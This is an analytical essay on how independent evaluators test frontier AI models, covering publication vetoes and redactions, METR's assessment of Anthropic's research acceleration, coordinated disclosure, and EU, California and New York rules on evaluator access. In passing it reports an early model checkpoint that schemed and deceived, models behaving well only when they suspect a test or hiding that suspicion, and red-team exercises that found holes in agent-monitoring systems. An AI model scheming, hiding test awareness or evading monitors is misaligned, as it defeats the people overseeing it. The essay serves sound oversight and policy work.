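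Fact-checking usually improves a report, provided the evaluator decides on the final text. Redaction removes evidence but can leave the conclusion in place, and the evaluator can mark where material was removed. A delayed report may be complete, but it comes too late for outsiders to question the release.

A veto over publication does the most damage because readers can't tell that anything is missing. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and finds serious problems in four, and the developers block three of those four reports. The public sees seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems, and concludes that about 14% of models have them when the true share is 40%. If the developers could only redact details, the public would still see the overall finding for all ten models.

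A developer that can delay publication indefinitely can, in practice, veto it. A right to redact "any non-public information" gives it almost the same power, because almost everything about an unreleased model is non-public, including its test scores. Evaluators therefore need a separate right to tell readers that the developer removed something and whether it was important.

### What different arrangements allow

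METR said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report, and that this requirement did not apply to the other reports on its website. OpenAI still required approval for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI described its reviews of such publications as checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A company can check for both without a right of approval. METR changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after the review, which is good evidence of how OpenAI used its power in that case but doesn't limit how it could use it in future.

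METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could use publicly, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

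Apollo Research publishes some of its own work, but many of its pre-release findings reach the public in documents that the developer writes. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo had advised against releasing an early checkpoint, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic released a later version that it judged to be much improved. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but readers of a system card can't see what the developer left out of a tester's section, so a link to the tester's own report would help.

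Britain's AISI has sometimes published results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Anonymity lets an institute describe the state of the technology without embarrassing a developer that cooperated voluntarily, but customers can't use the results to choose a product. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on named models, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes' testing agreements with developers are not public, so readers don't know what the companies could have removed from the reports.

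Evaluators are freest to publish when the developer has given them nothing, as with METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR labels each of its model reports "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so readers can see whether a developer might have influenced the report.

| Arrangement | What the developer may do | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or refuse the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
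| METR's risk report on four companies | Decide which non-public evidence appears | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and which conclusions depended on them |
| A tester's section in a system card | Choose what to include | Usually nothing |
| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models | Nothing | That no company took part |

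### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The arrangement with Anthropic had its hardest test in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse the data.

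*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it studied the company's records rather than testing the models.

Partway through the work, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says in its headline that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would have misjudged METR's independence.

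For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR exercised this right in the opening of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

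Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, though METR says it described all those that mattered to its conclusions. It admits readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

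### What a reader can still conclude

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and not everyone on the team agreed with the main estimate.

Some of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

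Even the lowest of these estimates is above 1, so progress on such tasks has probably sped up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and did not mention that the finding covered only well-specified tasks.

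The cause of the speed-up is harder for outsiders to judge. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If AI accounts for only half, the figure would be 1.5, and hiring or other ordinary factors would matter much more. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and the public version omits some of the evidence that METR used to weigh the explanations.

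Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted another conclusion, that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and regretted a redaction on this point. Rivals would want to see evidence about bottlenecks because it would show which problems Anthropic had solved, but readers need the same evidence to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

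Releasing everything would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. But outsiders might have found an interpretation that both groups had missed, and they can't repeat an analysis without seeing the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

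Ajeya Cotra had made a more general version of this argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because accountants agree on what correct books look like. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need the evidence to develop some. Cotra's argument applies especially to the November assessment, where METR had to use judgment to combine very different kinds of evidence.

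### The private and public versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published a second document that makes a better case for letting outsiders see secrets even when they can't publish them. Anthropic writes private and public versions of its reports on the risks from its own models. In August 2026, it acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible.

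METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the main indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as roughly two. The public wording was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions of the report could have known how close the speed-up was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review and let METR publish the disagreement, which is the best public evidence that Anthropic doesn't use those rights to remove criticism.

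The disagreement did take a long time to reach the public. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it discusses. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. Brinsa objects to such delays as much as to the missing evidence.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's redactions since at least 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it drafts with and without the redactions so that it could comment on the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

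Outside review of redactions protects readers from unjustified redactions but not from omissions. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet its section on automated research relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company could avoid review of its redactions by never including the sensitive material in the report. An outside reviewer should therefore judge everything the company's conclusions depend on, including material that was never in a draft.

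### Reasons to withhold

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't share everything about its safety work. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators have their own reason for secrecy, which is to keep their test questions out of training data. These reasons justify different kinds of secrecy for different lengths of time.

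A trade secret loses its value as rivals catch up, so a redaction that protects one could have an end date. Such a redaction also rarely has to hide the tester's conclusion. For example, when Carlini and colleagues extracted part of OpenAI's models with permission, they withheld the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at the company's request but still published everything a reader needed to understand the weakness.

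Information that helps an attacker can stay dangerous for much longer. METR's *Updates* report that two three-week exercises each found new vulnerabilities in a company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. One METR staff member attacked some of Anthropic's systems, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked some of OpenAI's. An exact description of an unrepaired weakness would help an intruder, and perhaps also a misbehaving model that came across it. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has repaired the weakness, though a similar gap may remain elsewhere. For a method of making a weapon, there is no equivalent repair that would weaken the case for secrecy.

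Test questions belong to the evaluator, which may need to hide them from the developer as well as the public. The network of government institutes recommends keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private. An evaluator can still publish a few sample questions and its scoring method, then release the rest when it retires the test. A developer can't use the need to keep test questions private as a reason to remove an unwelcome score.

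Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions could be commercial, safety-related or both. Information that would accelerate other developers is a trade secret, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast also has a safety reason to keep it from spreading. Either motive would justify the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which was behind the decision in a doubtful case. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

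Evaluators could make such cases easier to judge by labelling each important redaction with the reason for it. A cleared official might then read the trade secrets without seeing any attack methods. A company that marked an embarrassing result as a trade secret would also have to defend that label to the evaluator.

### The agreement on the cyber incidents

Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension requires both parties' agreement, so Anthropic could refuse one.

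METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for earlier warning signs and doesn't have to accept Anthropic's choice of evidence. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Otherwise, an engineer who remembers a warning that was left out of the written reports would have to stay silent or breach an employment contract.

Permission to share information with METR doesn't let METR publish it. Anthropic's summary of the agreement covers length and access but doesn't mention who may edit the findings, how long Anthropic may take to review them, or whether METR may publish if the two disagree. METR's rights in the November assessment would be a reasonable minimum here. The case for disclosure is stronger this time because the companies the models attacked have an interest in the findings and never agreed to take part.

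METR also depends on Anthropic to invite it to do this kind of work, and no publication clause can remove that dependence. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But an evaluator might soften a sentence to protect its next engagement, and readers would never see the original wording. METR's published disagreement over the August report is some evidence that it hasn't done so. Developers could reduce the temptation by agreeing to several engagements in advance.

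### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program wants users to know about it, but criminals can use the same announcement to attack them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a publication date so that the maker can repair the flaw before then. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

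The deadline gives the maker time to act but no veto, because the finder can publish once it passes. If a flaw affects several products, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass the report to all their makers.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this system to AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, giving the model's version, the steps to reproduce the problem, and its likely severity and victims. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, from ordinary security holes to harmful behaviour, and offer a safe harbour to people who follow the rules. The paper also proposes a coordination centre for AI, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

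Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce and repair than flaws in other software. A software flaw is usually either present in a given version or absent, but a model may give a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, so the report has to include how many times the tester tried. Developers can often fix a program by changing a few lines, but they may only be able to make a model's bad answer less likely, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. If the weights are public, the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

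The proposal also deals mainly with flaws in systems people already use, where every day of secrecy leaves users exposed. Before a release, no one outside the developer is exposed, and the developer can avoid the harm altogether by waiting.

### A dangerous capability three days before launch

Suppose an evaluator finds, three days before a planned launch, that a helpful-only model can reliably break into a widely used web browser. A 90-day deadline would be useless because the developer will decide whether to launch long before then.

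The evaluator should report the finding to the developer's safety lead within hours, by a route both have agreed on beforehand. The developer needs enough detail to repeat the test, since a hurried finding may be wrong. A one-day limit on fact-checking would leave two days to strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch. The evaluator should also tell a named government institute by Wednesday, before anyone knows whether the developer will act, because an official who hears about the finding only after the launch can do much less.

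The browser's maker also has to know, because only it can fix the flaw. The usual confidentiality terms make telling it difficult. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat all outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, including, in this case, one that describes a flaw in another company's product. A contract should let the evaluator report such a flaw to whoever can fix it, without saying which model found it. The browser's maker could then have its 90 days, even though the decision about the model can't wait that long.

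If the developer adds a safeguard the day before release, the evaluator should test it before the model is released. If there is no time, the system card should state that nobody outside the developer has tested the safeguard.

The developer may decide to launch anyway, and it may have good reasons. For instance, rival models may already have the same ability, or its safeguards may block nearly all such requests. The evaluator still shouldn't publish the attack, but on launch day it should be free to publish that it found a serious hacking capability, when it told the developer, and whether it has tested the safeguards since. This information would give criminals little help, and it would let customers and officials ask the developer why it launched.

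Current contracts don't reliably allow even that. The terms for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol allowed OpenAI to block any conclusion based on non-public information. The terms for the November assessment allowed Anthropic to redact the details, though METR could have told readers that an important redaction existed. An evaluator barred from publishing a result could open an ordinary account after the launch and repeat the test on the public model, as METR did with DeepSeek's. But the public model might refuse the test's requests, and the evaluator could then publish only that reassuring result, not the alarming one from before the launch.

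## How much access is enough, in law and in argument

Evaluators can report only what their access lets them find, even when they are free to publish. The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing to a legal rule on how much access they should have. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any.

### The EU Code of Practice

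The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers may also comply in other ways, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A developer that signs the code commits to giving its evaluation teams "adequate access" to a model before release. This includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering help. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information and time under the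 same provision as internal teams, but the developer must still run background checks on contractors who could reach the unreleased weights.

The words "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. In the code, "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a developer could withhold activations on the grounds that a particular test doesn't need them. The developer must also take account of the security risks of deeper access and protect the evaluation against them. A cautious company could read that as permission to offer less access.

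The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find qualified ones. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but the code doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other change, such as a new architecture or weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

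This exemption saves effort on trivial updates, but it has two weaknesses. First, models released before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as references even if no outsider tested them, provided the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think them unsafe. Second, each exempt model can become the reference for the next one once it has passed the developer's own full assessment, so ten small updates could add up to a considerable change without any outside test. The code requires a wide safety margin in these comparisons, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

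The code is more specific about access after release. Unless the exemption for similar models applies, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access must include the chain of thought where available. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release would benefit from the same deadline.

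### How the access levels fit the code

The code recognises three standards of appropriate practice. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to handle a risk. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code. Developers already give outsiders black-box access before release, and the code requires access to less protected versions after release. The paper infers that evaluators should get those versions before release too, since the security risk is similar. It classes AL2 as the state of the art because developers have at some time offered most of its operations. It classes AL3 as more innovative because outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model.

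This is the researchers' interpretation and doesn't bind the Commission. They warn that meeting "best practice" or even the "state of the art" may not be enough to comply. Under the code, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which would make AL2 the usual level for a risky model.

Apollo Research reads "state of the art" more broadly, to include access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. A developer that offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities but no activations would satisfy the narrower interpretation but not Apollo's. Apollo wants official guidelines to settle the question.

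Basing a legal standard on what developers already do also gives them some control over it. If they all stopped offering fine-tuning to outsiders, they could argue that it was no longer accepted practice. A fixed minimum, like the 20 business days, is harder for them to weaken.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved.

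SB 53 sets no minimum for the access, information or time that external evaluators get, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. The law does avoid discouraging early tests, because giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment and doesn't trigger the public report.

The law has more force once a developer makes a promise, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a framework guaranteed evaluators three weeks with a helpful-only model, giving them two days would break the law. But the developer could remove the guarantee by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this freedom and argues that without outside verification the state may catch only fairly egregious violations.

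New York's RAISE Act is now very similar, and neither state requires an outside test. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and public reports as identical. The wording differs slightly in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended act, which requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

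An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's original bill also included audits, but that neither state's final law kept them.

A newer bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would bring back annual audits and have a state office decide by July 2028 how much access auditors must get. These auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so they might never test a model. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to committee on 15 May.

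### The argument for deeper access

Since the law leaves so much open, developers and evaluators have to argue about how much access is enough. The case for deeper access has four steps:

1. Shallow tests miss some dangers.
2. Deeper tests miss fewer.
3. Developers can keep the added security risk small.
4. Testers should therefore get deeper access as the stakes rise.

**Shallow tests miss some dangers.** These misses can matter even though most criminals will also have only black-box access and may not find a danger that expert testers couldn't. A popular model has millions of users and stays on sale for months, while its testers may have had a week. The EU code accordingly requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. And if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its misbehaviour after release wouldn't depend on a criminal finding the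 right prompt.

**Deeper tests miss fewer risks.** Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which attacks on the internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. But much of this evidence comes from openly available models and may not carry over to the largest closed ones. Tools for reading activations can also mislead, and the results of two of Anthropic's methods for detecting test awareness agreed only weakly. These problems are a good reason to distrust precise estimates of how much white-box access helps, but they are a weaker objection to fine-tuning and log-probabilities, whose benefits are easier to measure. Developers could provide better evidence by letting outsiders test a closed model with white-box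 access.

**Developers can keep the added security risk small.** Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that APIs, confidentiality agreements and divided duties can handle most of the remaining risk. A developer might reply that precautions often fail in practice, as they did when strangers used Mythos Preview through a contractor's account. But the relevant risk is the one a tester adds, because developers' secrets are at risk even without evaluators. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have lost research secrets to theft. A tester who reads log-probabilities through an API probably adds little risk. Permission to change a model's internals is harder to defend on these grounds.

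**Testers should get deeper access as the stakes rise.** But developers learn the stakes partly from the tests. If a company assumes that an update is harmless and allows only a shallow test, the result may seem to confirm its assumption. Developers can reduce this problem by first looking at evidence that is easy to gather, such as benchmark scores and changes to the training method, and by letting evaluators ask for more access when a result is unclear. They could also test a few randomly chosen minor updates in depth to find out how often this initial evidence is wrong.

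### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how these claims fit together. All the figures for risks and detection rates are invented.

Suppose 5% of new models have a serious hidden danger. A shallow test finds it 50% of the time, and a deeper test 70%. The deeper test therefore catches the danger in an additional 1% of releases (0.05 × 0.20). Suppose the deeper access also adds a 0.1% chance of a leak.

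Let *H* be the harm that the developer averts by catching a danger in time, and *L* the cost of a leak. Deeper access pays when 0.01*H* is greater than 0.001*L*. In other words, it pays unless a leak costs more than ten times the harm averted. The general rule is that deeper access pays when

*L* / *H* < (chance of a hidden danger × gain in detection) / added leak risk.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs:

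| Chance of a hidden danger | Gain in detection | Added leak risk | Deeper access pays unless a leak costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 points | 0.1% | 10 times the harm averted |
| 0.5% | 20 points | 0.1% | The harm averted |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.1% | The harm averted |
| 5% | 20 points | 1% | The harm averted |
| 0.5% | 20 points | 1% | A tenth of the harm averted |

The rule also shows that the argument for deepening access as the stakes rise is incomplete. If a more capable model could do twice as much harm, but leaking it would also do twice as much damage, the ratio of *L* to *H* stays the same. Higher stakes then justify better security as much as deeper tests. A large jump in capability strengthens the case for deeper access mainly because it makes a hidden danger more likely.

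The stakes matter more once the calculation includes the cost of the test. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If greater depth costs an extra $500,000, it is worthwhile only when the harm averted exceeds $50 million, even with no risk of a leak. One of SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage, which is 20 times that figure.

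Nobody knows the real values. Outside evaluators have run far too few tests to measure a leak risk as low as 0.1%. Detection rates are just as uncertain, because researchers can't count the dangers that every test has missed. The example also assumes that developers act on every warning. If they acted on half, the break-even point would fall from ten times the harm to five.

A leak can also cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Someone who steals a helpful-only model gets every dangerous ability that the developer had found and put behind safeguards, plus any hidden ones. The leak could easily do more than ten times the harm that the deeper test averts. This is a strong reason not to hand over the weights, but it barely applies to sharing log-probabilities, which don't let anyone run the model.

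The costs and benefits also go to different people. Suppose deeper access adds a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $2 billion, and a 1% chance of catching a danger and averting $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would have paid 5%. For society as a whole, the expected benefit is $10 million and the expected cost is $2 million. The developer bears the same $2 million cost but expects a benefit of only $500,000, so it would refuse. When a leak would mainly hurt the public, the developer may instead spend too little on security. In both cases, the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide.

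### Parity, assurance levels and proportionate access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI proposed that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations relied on. A developer could offer less only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best, and raises the standard automatically as internal testing improves.

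Parity also gives developers an incentive to test less, because a developer that tests its model superficially has to give outsiders very little access. Apollo and AVERI partly fix this by setting a minimum that applies however little the developer tests. Parity covers the kind of access but not its length, so an internal team may have worked with a model for months before an outsider gets the same tools for eight days. Outsiders with the same access as employees should also accept similar security checks.

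**Assurance levels.** Brundage and colleagues start from how confident the public needs to be in an audit's conclusions. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far readers can rely on an audit of a company, including its staff and decisions. AALs are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit can still miss |
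|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access, chain of thought and logits | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
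| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data, hardware and sites | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which used interviews and internal records, had some features of AAL-2.

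Readers can use the levels to see what an audit could not have found, which they can't learn from a phrase like "independently tested". The levels are less useful for deciding what access an evaluator should get for a particular release, because they apply to the company as a whole.

**Proportionate access.** Hurel and colleagues at RUSI and the Frontier Model Forum favour access in proportion to risk, a principle that the EU code also applies to the depth of assessment. It avoids spending weeks on a trivial update. But "risk" could mean the danger of the model or the danger of giving access to it, and these can call for opposite levels of access. A model that can break into banks needs a deeper test, but a leak of it would also do more damage. The principle works better with two separate decisions about how deep the test must go and what security that depth requires.

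The approaches differ most clearly when applied to specific releases. Suppose a developer retrains a model to write better summaries, and its benchmark scores barely change. Later the developer builds a successor that can carry out network attacks that the old model always failed at.

| Approach | Better summaries | New hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | The tools used for internal tests, and at least Apollo and AVERI's minimum | All the tools used for internal tests, including any for activations or steering |
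| Assurance levels | Earlier conclusions stand if the change isn't material | New review before the public relies on earlier conclusions; AAL-2 for a leading company |
| Proportionate access | AL1, or no new outside test | AL2 or AL3, with stricter security |
| EU code | Developer may skip outside evaluators | Outside evaluators with "adequate" access, if the developer can find any |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Perhaps no new report | Report on the extent of outside involvement, which may be none |

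For the summary update, proportionate access gives the most sensible result. Apollo and AVERI's minimum would require access to fine-tuning and activations for a change that probably doesn't need it, although the developer could try to show that it was unnecessary. For the model with the new hacking ability, parity is better because the developer's own staff will probably use their best tools on it, and outsiders with weaker tools couldn't check the results.

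But someone has to decide whether an update is minor, and the summary model could have changed in ways that benchmarks don't measure. For example, retraining might have taught it to stop writing down its suspicion that it was being tested. Under the EU code, the developer makes the first judgement and must justify it in a report to the AI Office. An outside evaluator should see that justification too, and be able to ask for a deeper test before release.
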